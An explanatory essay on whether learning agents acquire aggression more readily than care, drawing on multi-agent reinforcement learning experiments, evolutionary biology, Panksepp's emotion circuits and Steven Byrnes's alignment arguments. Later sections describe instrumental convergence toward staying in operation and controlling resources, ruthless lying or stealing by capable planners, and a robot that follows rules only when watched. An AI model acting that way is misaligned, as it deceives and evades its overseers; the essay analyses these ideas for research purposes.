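# Do learning agents acquire aggression more readily than care?

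## What counts as aggression, care and learning "more readily"

Animals and some computer programs learn from reward by trying actions and repeating the ones that turn out well. When several such learners share an environment, they also learn how to treat one another. A learner may come to attack a rival, look after a companion, or ignore both. Neuroscientists, biologists and computer scientists have all asked whether attack comes more easily than care. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that mammals inherit separate brain circuits for rage and for care. Biologists ask how natural selection could favour an animal that helps another to its own disadvantage, while computer scientists put learning programs into simple games and observe how they treat each other.

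These fields use many of the same terms, but not always with the same meanings. In *Social semantics*, a review of the terms biologists use for social behaviour, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) warned that loose usage can start disputes between people who agree. "Easier" is as ambiguous as "altruism", since a behaviour can be easy to provoke but hard to learn.

### Reward, policy and the self-interested learner

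Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number the learner receives after each action, such as 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for anything else. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it perceives. In one common method, Q-learning, the program estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to in each situation. After each action, it moves that action's estimate a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and its highest estimate for any action in the next situation. An action that earns no reward itself can therefore get a high estimate because it leads to reward later, and much of the argument about aggression depends on this.

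How far ahead the learner looks depends on a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. The learner tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. With γ at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003 per cent, and a learner of that kind has next to no reason to disable a competitor now for the sake of food later.

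A self-interested learner's reward depends only on what happens to itself. Another agent's hunger or injury affects that reward only by changing what happens to the learner. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of such learners, each of which treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. "Self-interested" describes only the reward, so such a learner may share or attack, depending on which earns it more reward. An agent can instead have an other-regarding reward, a part of its reward that rises or falls with another agent's condition.

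### Where the reward comes from

In artificial intelligence, an engineer writes the reward function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) traces animals' motivation instead to evolution across generations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise infers that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preference, since nobody specifies a reward function for an organism.

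Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired, from secondary rewards, which are events that an animal learns to value during its life because they predict primary ones. To see what primary rewards evolution might favour, they put a learning agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They then tested 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best function based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because functions that made relief from thirst too rewarding kept the agent from getting thirsty but still did badly on fitness.

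So the reward that serves fitness best need not be a copy of fitness. Selection could build in a reward for feeding young, or for beating a rival, without the animal learning what either is good for. "Acquiring" aggression or care can therefore mean either that evolution or a designer attached reward to the act itself, or that an individual discovered, within a lifetime or a training run, that the act leads to some other reward. A mother rat with a built-in reward for tending pups is a poor comparison for a program that has to discover tending from scratch, and the same applies to fighting.

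### Aggression, care, defection and cooperation

Aggression-like behaviour is action that harms or removes another agent, regardless of what, if anything, the agent that acts feels. Psychologists usually define aggression more narrowly. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a review of experiments on people, requires clear intent to harm, which excludes a surgeon's incision. But definitions vary even for humans. *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression* lists one definition that requires an attack driven by emotion and another that includes "instrumental" aggression, which may involve neither anger nor intent to harm.

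An observer can check only the behaviour of a small neural network moving about a grid, but a purely behavioural definition also counts accidents. Leibo and colleagues' agents, for instance, still took a random action on one step in ten at the end of training. One of their eight possible actions was firing a beam at whatever stood ahead, so chance alone would produce about one shot every eighty steps. A single shot therefore means little, and the useful measure is how often a policy produces harm and how that rate changes with circumstances.

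Care-like behaviour is action that improves another agent's condition, at some cost to the actor and with no return required. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a possible case. Agents trained to keep their own internal state in balance behaved prosocially only when a partner's distress also disturbed that state. The relief they get from helping doesn't disqualify them, because every reward learner does what its reward favours. If reward counted as a return, no learner could qualify as caring. The cost therefore has to be measured in something other than reward, such as food, energy, time or safety.

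Defection and cooperation belong to social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by being selfish, or fears being exploited, though all do better by cooperating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, and each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
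| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues call the temptation to get 4 instead of 3 "greed" and the wish to avoid getting 0 "fear". A social dilemma needs at least one of the two, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Mutual cooperation must also score higher than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (here 3 against an average of 2).

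These numbers don't show what the players physically do. In Wolfpack, one of two games built by Leibo and colleagues, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are close by. A wolf that hunts alone is defecting, but it does nothing to the other wolf. Wolves that hunt together are cooperating, but neither needs to have any regard for the other, because the joint capture gives each a larger reward. In the other game, Gathering, defection is aggression, because the defecting agent shoots its rival out of the game. Cooperating there only means leaving the rival alone. A finding that agents "learned to defect" is therefore no evidence of aggression until one knows what defecting involves in that game, and a finding that they "learned to cooperate" is even weaker evidence of care.

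### Matching harm with help

The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, sorted social acts by whether the actor gains or loses and whether its neighbours gain or lose. With the names that biologists now use, and an example in each cell, his diagram looks like this:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: a bird helps to raise another's chicks because a larger group is safer for all | Selfishness: a gull kills a neighbour's chicks and so thins out the competition |
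| **Actor loses** | Altruism: a sterile worker ant helps to raise the queen's offspring | Spite: a honeybee worker spends time and energy destroying other workers' eggs |

Hamilton marked the gain–gain cell "selected" and the loss–loss cell "counter-selected", and put question marks in the other two. (He later showed that spite can evolve under narrow conditions.) As West and colleagues stress, gains and losses here mean effects on the number of offspring over a whole lifetime. By that measure, a parent can gain by feeding its young, even though it gives up food and energy to do so. Measured by energy spent this season, the same act is a loss. Any claim about help that leaves the helper worse off therefore needs a stated measure and period.

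Aggression-like behaviour covers both cells of the right-hand column, while care-like behaviour covers only the altruism cell, because its definition requires the actor to lose something. Finding more instances of aggression than of care therefore shows little, since the wider category was always likely to have more. The usual contrast has a worse problem, because it compares the gull, which gains by harming, with the ant, which loses by helping. The gull's behaviour is easier to explain because of that gain. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a paper on cooperation in bacteria, makes the general point that an act which plainly benefits the actor needs no special explanation, whether it helps or harms others. The proper comparison is between the gull and the bird that gains by helping, and between the ant and the honeybee that gains nothing by destroying eggs.

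Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024), in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, carried the scheme over from genes to learning and rational choice. Let a be the direct effect of an act on the actor, b its effect on the recipient, and s the actor's "stake" in the recipient, meaning the share of b that eventually comes back to the actor. The act is worthwhile when

a + s·b > 0

Hamilton's rule uses the same reasoning, with genetic relatedness in place of the stake. If the stake s is zero, the other's fate makes no difference to the actor, so only the direct payoff a matters, and help and harm with the same a are equally worthwhile. Now suppose the act lowers the actor's direct payoff by 1. Helping the recipient by 3 is worthwhile if s is above one third, and harming the recipient by 3 is worthwhile if s is below minus one third. These conditions are symmetric, so if learners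 do take to harm more readily, the reason must be how often each kind of opportunity arises, how hard each is to carry out, or whether stakes tend to be positive or negative.

Evolutionary evidence on costly acts goes against the common impression that aggression arises more readily than care. In *Spite*, Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) concluded that selection for spite needs much rarer conditions than selection for altruism. One reason is that indiscriminate spite cannot evolve, according to *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, because the harm must fall on individuals less similar to the actor than those who benefit from it. Helping can evolve without such targeting where relatives stay close together. Humans may be an exception, as *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes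 costly harm as rare in other animals but surprisingly common in people.

Behaviours classed as spite or altruism also often turn out to benefit the actor once delayed returns are counted. Foster and colleagues list a dozen or so behaviours that biologists had described as spiteful but that probably benefit the actor. Hamilton had already suggested a similar explanation for a caterpillar that eats every later arrival in an ear of maize, although there is food for several. The habit may date from an ancestral maize with smaller ears. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 3, whatever the other does, so cooperating is altruism. If the players meet again and the favour is returned, the cooperator can gain overall, and West and colleagues therefore class "reciprocal altruism" as mutual benefit.

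### Four measures of "more readily"

"More readily" can mean that the behaviour appears even when the act itself earns no reward. The game Gathering was built to allow this test. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and either may fire a beam; two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Tagging a rival earns nothing, yet Leibo and colleagues' agents learned to do it often where apples were scarce, because a lone agent has all the apples to itself. A matching test of care would give no reward for the helpful act but let it lead to reward later, as tagging does. Otherwise, the test would compare aggression that benefits the agent with care that doesn't.

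A separate question is breadth, the range of conditions under which the behaviour appears. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and removal lasted long, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could gather them, even the agents that discounted the future least did not learn to attack. Breadth depends on which conditions the experimenter includes, so testing mostly environments with scarce resources would make aggression look close to universal.

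Readiness can also be measured by the amount of learning required, in training steps or network size. In Gathering, larger networks attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to difficulty, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple. In Wolfpack, larger networks defected less, because there the joint hunt is the harder skill. Whether aggression in Gathering comes readily therefore depends on the measure, since it needs no reward of its own but is harder to learn than peaceful foraging.

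Durability is the hardest of the four to judge from existing experiments. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, differences in beam use between environments appeared early in a run of 40 million steps and mostly persisted, and when the rate did change later, it nearly always rose. But each environment stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show whether aggression outlasts its cause. Testing that would mean training agents where resources are scarce, moving them to where resources are plentiful, and measuring how often they use the beam as they continue to learn. The equivalent test for care would be to remove whatever reward taught the agents to help and measure how long they keep helping.

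## The case that aggression is older than care

Mammals may take to aggression more readily than to care because the brain systems for aggression are older. The most detailed version of this idea comes from Panksepp's theory of emotion, which holds that every mammal inherits seven primary emotional systems. Each is a circuit below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that produces one emotion and the behaviour that goes with it. Panksepp wrote their names in capitals to distinguish the proposed circuits from rage or care in the ordinary sense. Montag and Panksepp (2017), in *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality*, assigned four of the seven, including RAGE, to a "reptilian" layer deep in the brain, and the other three, including CARE, to a layer that developed further in mammals.

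For this argument to settle the question about learning, RAGE must be older than CARE, and what is older must be easier for a learner to acquire. Panksepp's experiments mainly provide evidence about whether the circuits exist.

### The seven systems and how Panksepp mapped them

| System | What it does | Feeling | Layer, in Montag and Panksepp's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and the pursuit of food, water, mates and other needs | Pleasant | Reptilian |
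| LUST | Prompts sexual desire and mating | Pleasant | Reptilian |
| FEAR | Prompts escape from danger | Unpleasant | Reptilian |
| RAGE | Prompts defence of life and resources | Unpleasant | Reptilian |
| CARE | Prompts nurture and protection of the young | Pleasant | Mammalian |
| PANIC | Causes distress at separation, and calls that bring a carer back | Unpleasant | Mammalian |
| PLAY | Gets young animals to wrestle and chase, and so to learn social limits | Pleasant | Mammalian |

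Panksepp's main method was to pass a weak current through an electrode in a small region of an animal's brain. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007), he stressed that the current carries no information, yet the animal responds with coherent behaviour, such as a complete attack. The organisation must therefore come from the stimulated brain circuit. To find out whether the animal likes the state, the experimenter lets it switch the current on or off, or checks whether it later returns to the place where it received the current.

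Drugs can help distinguish one emotional circuit from another. Panksepp noticed that opioid withdrawal resembled the distress of a broken relationship, and suspected that social attachment relies on the brain's own opioids. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) recounts that his group then found that low doses of morphine soothed the distress calls of puppies separated from company. Such doses do less to reduce fear, whereas benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, reduce fear strongly and separation distress only weakly. A single circuit for feeling bad would not produce that pattern. The result separates FEAR from PANIC, but it does not test RAGE or CARE.

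The third method is to destroy tissue and see which behaviour disappears. Davis and Montag describe a review of experiments on rats that lost their cortex soon after birth. These rats grew to nearly normal weight, and most components of their attack and defence were intact. Six of eight females raised their litters, and cleaned and suckled the pups normally. Young rats without a cortex also played as much as intact ones. When 16 graduate students watched a pair of juveniles for half an hour, one with a cortex and one without, most of them picked the intact rat as the one that had been operated on. Rats therefore don't need a cortex to fight or to care for their young. This counts against the idea that care is something the higher brain adds to an already aggressive animal.

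### RAGE and CARE

Being attacked triggers RAGE, and so does frustration, such as when an expected reward fails to arrive or a rival disputes a territory. Panksepp also listed physical restraint as a trigger. The animal's response can range from warning calls to open attack, with strong bodily arousal. *Psychoanalysis and Affective Neuroscience* links RAGE, like the other unpleasant systems, to stress hormones. Panksepp listed substance P, acetylcholine and glutamate as the chemical messengers that promote RAGE in the brain.

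The circuit connects three regions: the medial amygdala, the medial hypothalamus at the base of the brain, and the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a column of tissue in the midbrain. Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger found that stimulating any of the three could provoke rage in cats. Stimulating the amygdala no longer worked once they had destroyed either the hypothalamic or the PAG part of the path. Stimulating the hypothalamus worked without the amygdala but not without the PAG, and stimulating the PAG worked without either of the others. Cats with small lesions in what the researchers called the "hissing zone" of the PAG neither hissed nor attacked when they met a dog. The most important part of the circuit is therefore also the lowest, which fits the idea that rage is ancient but doesn't show when it evolved.

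CARE gives adults the urge to nurture and protect their young, and Montag and Panksepp add that it may help to keep adult partners together. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) describes its function as forming a bond between parent and offspring that lasts through the long dependence of young mammals. Hormonal changes around birth prepare a mother to care for her young, and the young trigger the caring. Panksepp's map of the circuit includes the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus, which contains the medial preoptic area (MPOA), and midbrain regions that also serve SEEKING. *Depression in adolescence and young adulthood* (2025) names opioids, oxytocin and prolactin as messengers in both CARE and the separation-distress system. Oxytocin also drives labour and the release of milk, and prolactin drives milk production, so care shares some of its chemistry with birth and nursing.

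CARE is only partly new, however. Montag and Panksepp describe it as deeply entwined with SEEKING, the general-purpose system for pursuing whatever an animal needs. In their account, a mother searching for a lost pup uses the same ancient system as one searching for food. If so, CARE was added to an existing system, and much of what makes a parent active and persistent is as old as RAGE.

### Hunting and fights between males

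Some attacks come from SEEKING rather than RAGE. For his doctoral dissertation, Panksepp electrically stimulated the brains of rats and produced two kinds of attack. In the first, an agitated rat attacked another rat, and in the second, a calm rat killed a mouse with what researchers call a "quiet bite". The rats worked to turn off the current that caused the first kind and to turn on the current that caused the second. Later work traced the quiet bite to SEEKING. A hunting animal is pursuing food and doesn't need to be angry at its prey.

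*The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* similarly distinguishes defensive aggression, which is emotional and hard to control, from predatory aggression, which is controlled and involves little bodily arousal. Yet the review also counts predators' behaviour as a form of rage. Anyone who follows that usage will find RAGE in more animals and situations than Panksepp did.

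Fights between males are another kind of aggression, which *The Brain Emotional Systems in Addictions* connects with competition for mates and social rank. The contestants threaten each other, the loser submits or withdraws, and in most species the fights rarely end in death. Attacking a rival to establish dominance can be rewarding in itself, whereas rats try to escape the state that RAGE stimulation produces. Panksepp considered making social dominance an eighth system, but found the evidence insufficient and classed it as acquired behaviour. If he was right, animals learn much of their fighting over rank, and an inherited RAGE circuit explains only part of it.

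Experiments on motivation divide attacks in another way. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* reports a study in which rats on the offensive crossed an electrified grid to reach an opponent, while rats on the defensive would not, since they attacked only when they could not escape. In rodents, the two kinds of attack also depend on different parts of the medial amygdala. The paper associates offensive attack with anger and defensive attack with fear. "Defensive" therefore covers rage in one classification and fear in another, so a claim about how old "defensive aggression" is will be unclear unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

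These distinctions limit what an ancient RAGE circuit could explain about artificial learners. The agents in Gathering shot their rivals without provocation, to get more apples. If that behaviour has a counterpart among Panksepp's systems, SEEKING is a better candidate than RAGE. But SEEKING also provides much of the motivation for parental care, so the comparison gives no reason to expect agents to learn aggression more readily than care.

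### Which came first?

Montag and Panksepp took their layers from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who divided the human brain into a reptilian, an old mammalian and a new mammalian part. They call the division a "didactic simplification", and many specialists in brain evolution reject it as an account of how the brain evolved. The order can also be based on function. Davis and Montag write that animals first needed to explore, compete for resources, escape danger and mate, and that mammals, with their more social way of life, then acquired systems for nurturing, staying in contact and play.

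Panksepp's stimulation experiments cannot show that RAGE is older than CARE. He reported that researchers could evoke RAGE from essentially the same brain regions in rats, cats and primates, so the common ancestor of those species probably had the circuit. But he also held that CARE is present in all mammals, so the same reasoning places it in early mammals too. To show that RAGE is older, researchers would have to find it in animals from earlier branches, such as fish and lizards, and show that those animals lack CARE.

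*Depression in adolescence and young adulthood* describes aggression as older than care, attributing RAGE to all vertebrates but CARE only to mammals and some birds. The presence of CARE in birds is hard to reconcile with the idea that it belongs to a mammalian layer. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago, so CARE either evolved separately in the two lines or is older than mammals. If it evolved separately, evolution has produced care at least twice, which gives little reason to think that care is difficult to build.

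There is still good reason to expect that fighting came first. A species that abandons its eggs has rivals for food, space and mates, but no use for a circuit that tends offspring. Selection can favour care only once there are young that benefit from it. The likely order therefore reflects which behaviour became useful first, and it would be the same if both were equally easy to evolve.

### Lorenz and Eibl-Eibesfeldt on the origin of love

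The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had reached a similar order decades earlier by watching animals. In *On Aggression*, first published in German in 1963, he used "aggression" only for fighting within a species, so like Panksepp he excluded hunting. By "love" he meant a lasting bond between two individuals that recognise each other. Lorenz argued that love requires aggression but not the reverse. Most reptiles fight without forming personal bonds, while every animal he knew to form such bonds also fights its own kind.

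Lorenz's best-known example was the greylag goose. A gander attacks an outsider, or pretends to, then returns to his mate calling loudly, and she joins in. Lorenz thought this "triumph ceremony" evolved from redirected attack. In his account, the gander directs at a third party a threat he might have made against his mate, and over many generations the shared display became what holds the pair together.

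Even if Lorenz was right about geese, his claim is about bonds, and an animal can care for another without a bond. A fish guarding its eggs gives up feeding time and takes risks for offspring it does not recognise individually. The pattern across species also does not show that aggression gave rise to love. Animals that stay in one place with the same neighbours may need both to defend a territory and to recognise a partner, so aggression and love could occur together without one having produced the other.

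Lorenz's student Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt agreed that aggression is inborn but traced love to a different origin. In *Love and Hate*, he argued that the capacity for a personal bond evolved along with care for the young. Each child repeats some of this history by first learning to love through its mother. Eibl-Eibesfeldt found traces of this origin in adult behaviour, such as kissing, which he derived from the mouth-to-mouth feeding of infants.

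*Love and Hate* argues against a popular picture of humans as born killers whom only culture restrains. It holds that aggressive and altruistic behaviour are both products of evolution, and that the mechanisms that form bonds are aggression's "natural opponents". On this view, fighting may still be older than parental care, but love evolved from care, not from fighting. That removes the part of Lorenz's argument that is most interesting for the question of readiness, the suggestion that an animal has to be aggressive before it can be affectionate, and leaves only a difference in age between aggression and care.

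### Are RAGE and CARE real units?

Any claim about which circuit is older assumes that such circuits exist. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett challenged that assumption in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006). She reasoned that if anger were a natural category, its instances should share a recognisable pattern in the body and brain, but bodily measurements and brain scans had not consistently shown one. Barrett proposed that people construct anger or fear from general pleasant or unpleasant feelings, using learned concepts.

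Panksepp replied that Barrett had relied on the weaker kind of evidence. A scan records activity that accompanies an emotion, whereas stimulation produces the emotion. He was not surprised that scans had missed the circuits. People have to lie still in a scanner, so they cannot sob or lash out, and it is hard to make them very angry there. The circuits themselves are small, slow-firing and tangled together. Researchers who had induced strong feelings first and then used a slower imaging method had found distinct patterns below the cortex. Surgeons who stimulated deep brain regions in patients had also set off sadness, panic and laughter. By Panksepp's count, only about 2 per cent of the research Barrett cited was on emotion in animals.

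The reply supports the existence of organised behaviour better than it supports a particular number of emotions. Panksepp conceded that the systems overlap and interact a great deal, and that researchers need better ways to tell one animal feeling from another. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions*, for example, lists the PAG among the key areas for both SEEKING and PANIC. The PAG is also the most important part of the RAGE path, so an old brain region can be shared by several systems.

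The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepted that animals inherit circuits for dealing with danger but objected to naming them after feelings. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), he proposed the term "survival circuits" for circuits that serve functions such as defence, feeding and reproduction. When a rat freezes at a sound it has learned to associate with a shock, a survival circuit has detected a threat and responded to it. For LeDoux, the freezing does not show whether the rat feels afraid.

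Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because attack and parental care are behaviours, and we can date them without knowing what the animal feels. Panksepp noted that Barrett left room for inherited systems that control behaviour. But she also questioned whether everyday categories match anything in the brain, and this matters here because "aggression" seems not to. Angry attack, hunting and contests over rank differ in their triggers, in whether the animal seeks them out and, at least in part, in their circuits. They may also differ in age, and the evidence that RAGE is ancient covers only angry attack.

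### From "older" to "easier to learn"

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay brought Panksepp's scheme into artificial intelligence with *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), a paper on how to give machines goals that are compatible with human values. They suggested that human values have three sources: values shared with other mammals, human powers of thought, and a long history of social and cultural change. Affective neuroscience, the field Panksepp founded, would help to describe the first. Their proposal concerns what a machine should know about people, and it gives no reason to expect that a machine will have a RAGE or CARE system of its own, or will develop one before the other.

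Even in animals, it is doubtful that older emotions are easier to learn. Davis and Montag emphasise that the primary emotions require no learning, and that nobody has to teach a child to become angry. Individuals learn when to have the emotion and what to do about it. Panksepp gave the example of rats, which at first fear pain, sudden noises and the smell of a cat, and come to fear the sight of a cat only after one has threatened them. If the theory is right, the capacity for rage and the urge to tend pups are both innate in rats, whichever evolved first. How long ago an ability evolved is also an unreliable guide to how fast an individual learns it. Speech is among the most recent human abilities, yet small children pick it up without lessons.

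Panksepp's theory also gives a reason to expect animals to learn care more readily than aggression. Davis and Montag treat the feelings that come with each system as built-in rewards and punishments. CARE, the younger system, is pleasant and RAGE is unpleasant, so an animal should learn to repeat what arouses CARE and avoid what arouses RAGE. Anger can still teach an animal to attack if the attack drives off an intruder and so ends the unpleasant state. Winning a contest over rank may also bring its own pleasure.

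An artificial learner doesn't inherit circuits like RAGE unless someone builds them in, so the long history of RAGE in mammals gave the agents in Gathering no advantage in learning to shoot. Language models are a partial exception, because they learn from text by people who have been both angry and tender. Such text could pass on either kind of behaviour, but how much of each it contains depends on what people write about, not on how old the circuits in their brains are.

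The reason aggression evolved before care might also apply to training. If fighting came first because rivals existed before dependent young did, then programs that train among rivals, with nobody who needs their help, should also learn to harm before they learn to help, because of their surroundings rather than because harming is easier. Simulated evolution could separate these two explanations. An experimenter would give a population both rivals and helpless offspring from the first generation, make driving off rivals and feeding offspring equally valuable for reproduction, and record which behaviour spread first. If attack still came first in most runs, the earlier presence of rivals could not be the whole reason, and the case for aggression as the easier behaviour would no longer depend on the history of the mammalian brain.

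## The case that care needs its own reward and harm does not

A program can benefit from attacking even though it has no rage circuit. When several agents want the same limited resource, each gets more of it if a rival is out of the way, so removing rivals can serve many different goals. Writers on AI safety call the general pattern instrumental convergence, in which agents with quite different goals come to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and controlling resources. Helping another agent for nothing in return takes food, time or safety from the helper, and it serves only a goal that includes the other agent's welfare.

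If this argument is right, a reinforcement learning agent should learn to hit rivals but not to give to them. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it will eventually do both. Hitting a rival gets it more food, which raises its estimate of the value of hitting. When it gives food away, it has less and gets nothing in return, so its estimate of the value of giving falls. For the agent to keep giving, evolution or an engineer has to make the other agent's gain part of its reward.

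### Two foragers

Suppose two foragers share a patch where one apple ripens every four steps, so each gets an apple every eight steps on average. Either can attack the other, which takes five steps and disables the rival for 25. The attacker picks nothing during the attack, so it gives up 5 × 1/8 = 0.625 apples. While the rival is disabled, the attacker gets every apple instead of every other one, which adds 25 × 1/8 = 3.125 apples. The attacker gains 2.5 apples overall, even though its reward has no term for what happens to the rival.

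Now suppose apples are so plentiful that each forager picks one every two steps whether or not the other is there. An attacker then gives up 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 apples to make the same attack and gains nothing. Even when apples are scarce, attacking is not always worthwhile. If ten foragers share the original patch, an attacker alone gives up apples to remove one rival but shares the benefit with the eight others that remain.

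| Patch | Cost of attack (apples) | Gain (apples) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two foragers, one apple every four steps | 0.625 | 3.125 | +2.5 |
| Two foragers, each picking one apple every two steps regardless | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Ten foragers, one apple every four steps | 0.125 | 0.07 | −0.06 |

The attacker also needs a weapon that works often enough. With two foragers and scarce apples, a successful attack gains the attacker five times as many apples as it gives up by attacking, so attacking is worthwhile only if more than one attempt in five succeeds. The attacker needs some foresight too, because if its discount factor γ is below about 0.87, the apples it loses at once outweigh the ones it gains later. The calculation changes again if the rival can strike back. These calculations are consistent with the behavior of Leibo and colleagues' agents in Gathering, which fired more when apples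 were scarce and hits removed rivals for a long time.

For the matching case of help, let a forager give away food that costs it 1 and is worth 3 to a hungry companion. Write w for the weight that the giver's reward puts on the companion's gain. The gift changes the giver's reward by

−1 + 3w

so, as with Stewart and colleagues' "stake", it pays only if w is above one third. Here, though, nothing has to come back to the giver, because w is simply part of how evolution or an engineer set up the reward. For a self-interested learner w is zero, and every such gift is a loss of 1, even if it saves the companion's life.

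The comparison so far is uneven because the attack benefits the attacker, while the gift is assumed not to benefit the giver. An attack that takes as much from the attacker as the gift takes from the giver, and brings nothing back, is worthwhile only if w is below minus one third. Pointless cruelty therefore needs its own reward just as much as unreturned kindness does. Help that benefits the helper needs no such reward, as when a forager frees a trapped companion because it takes two of them to shake the tree.

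The remaining claim is that self-interested agents benefit from harming others more often than from helping them. There is some reason to believe this, since a disabled rival leaves its apples behind whatever its policy is, whereas a helper gets something back only if the companion then does something useful. But a disabled rival can't shake trees. Which of these matters more depends on the environment and can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone.

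### Byrnes on why company does not create kindness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument about future AI that learns by reinforcement and planning, as he thinks the brain does. He believes that much decent behaviour in humans comes from a built-in reward for other people's approval. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, predicts that reinforcement-learning agents will have no such reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

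In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) says a very capable system can find actions that work either by searching for whatever achieves its goal or by imitating skilled people. He argues that this kind of search is ruthless by default, because it will settle on lying or stealing whenever they work best. Imitation carries over some of the decency of the people imitated, so he exempts today's language models. Humans also pursue goals by planning and reward, but Byrnes credits evolution with giving them social instincts that restrain them.

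Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn to be kind to other agents just by growing up among them. He points out that people grow up among pocket calculators and learn to use and repair them without becoming attached to them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against copies of itself, did not learn kindness either. A critic replied that Go is a poor test because one player can win only if the other loses. The critic expected that an agent in a setting where both sides can gain would learn what others want and find ways to reach its own goals that are compatible with theirs.

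Byrnes answered with the example of brewers and yeast. Both benefit, yet the brewer needs no motive beyond self-interest. The example supports his point about motives, but it also shows a self-interested party reliably feeding another organism and keeping it warm. Help of that kind is easy to learn. It isn't care as defined here, because the brewer gets beer in return and would presumably stop helping once the yeast was spent.

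Praise may not fill the gap, even though people reward one another for being helpful. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He predicts, without an experimental result, that the robot will end up wanting to be noticed following the rules, so it could still break them in private. Someone who believes in learned kindness can reply that friendliness is rewarded in nearly any company, so the habit may spread well beyond the situations that taught it. But a learner that keeps learning will have chances to find out that unobserved kindness goes unrewarded. Experiments are needed to show how quickly it would then drop the habit.

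### Built-in rewards for sympathy and spite

Byrnes bases his view of machines on a theory of the human brain. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) describes the brain as having a reward function that treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that includes dozens of other innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) places the social drives, which are the relevant ones here, in what he calls the Steering Subsystem. This is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify how it works. The cortex and several other regions form a Learning Subsystem, which starts with very little knowledge.

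"Friend" is a learned concept, so it is not obvious how a fixed circuit could reward someone for a friend's good fortune. In the magazine Asterisk, an AI researcher sympathetic to the theory explains Byrnes's answer. Part of the Learning Subsystem learns to predict the Steering Subsystem's next reaction, and those predictions connect learned concepts to inborn reactions. For example, a baby laughs at being tickled, which is a mild threat in a safe setting. An adult laughs at a joke because the brain has learned to treat more abstract situations the same way.

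Some findings in biology make inborn social rewards plausible. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many separate rewards and reflexes into those regions. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and so drive the animal to seek company. These findings don't confirm the particular mechanism, whose details Asterisk describes as far from validated. They also don't show that an animal without such rewards could never learn to care.

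Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, sets out four social rewards, which differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and in whether that person is thinking about oneself:

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| **The other's feelings in general** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when an enemy suffers |
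| **The other's feelings about oneself** | Approval Reward: it feels good to be liked and admired | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight |

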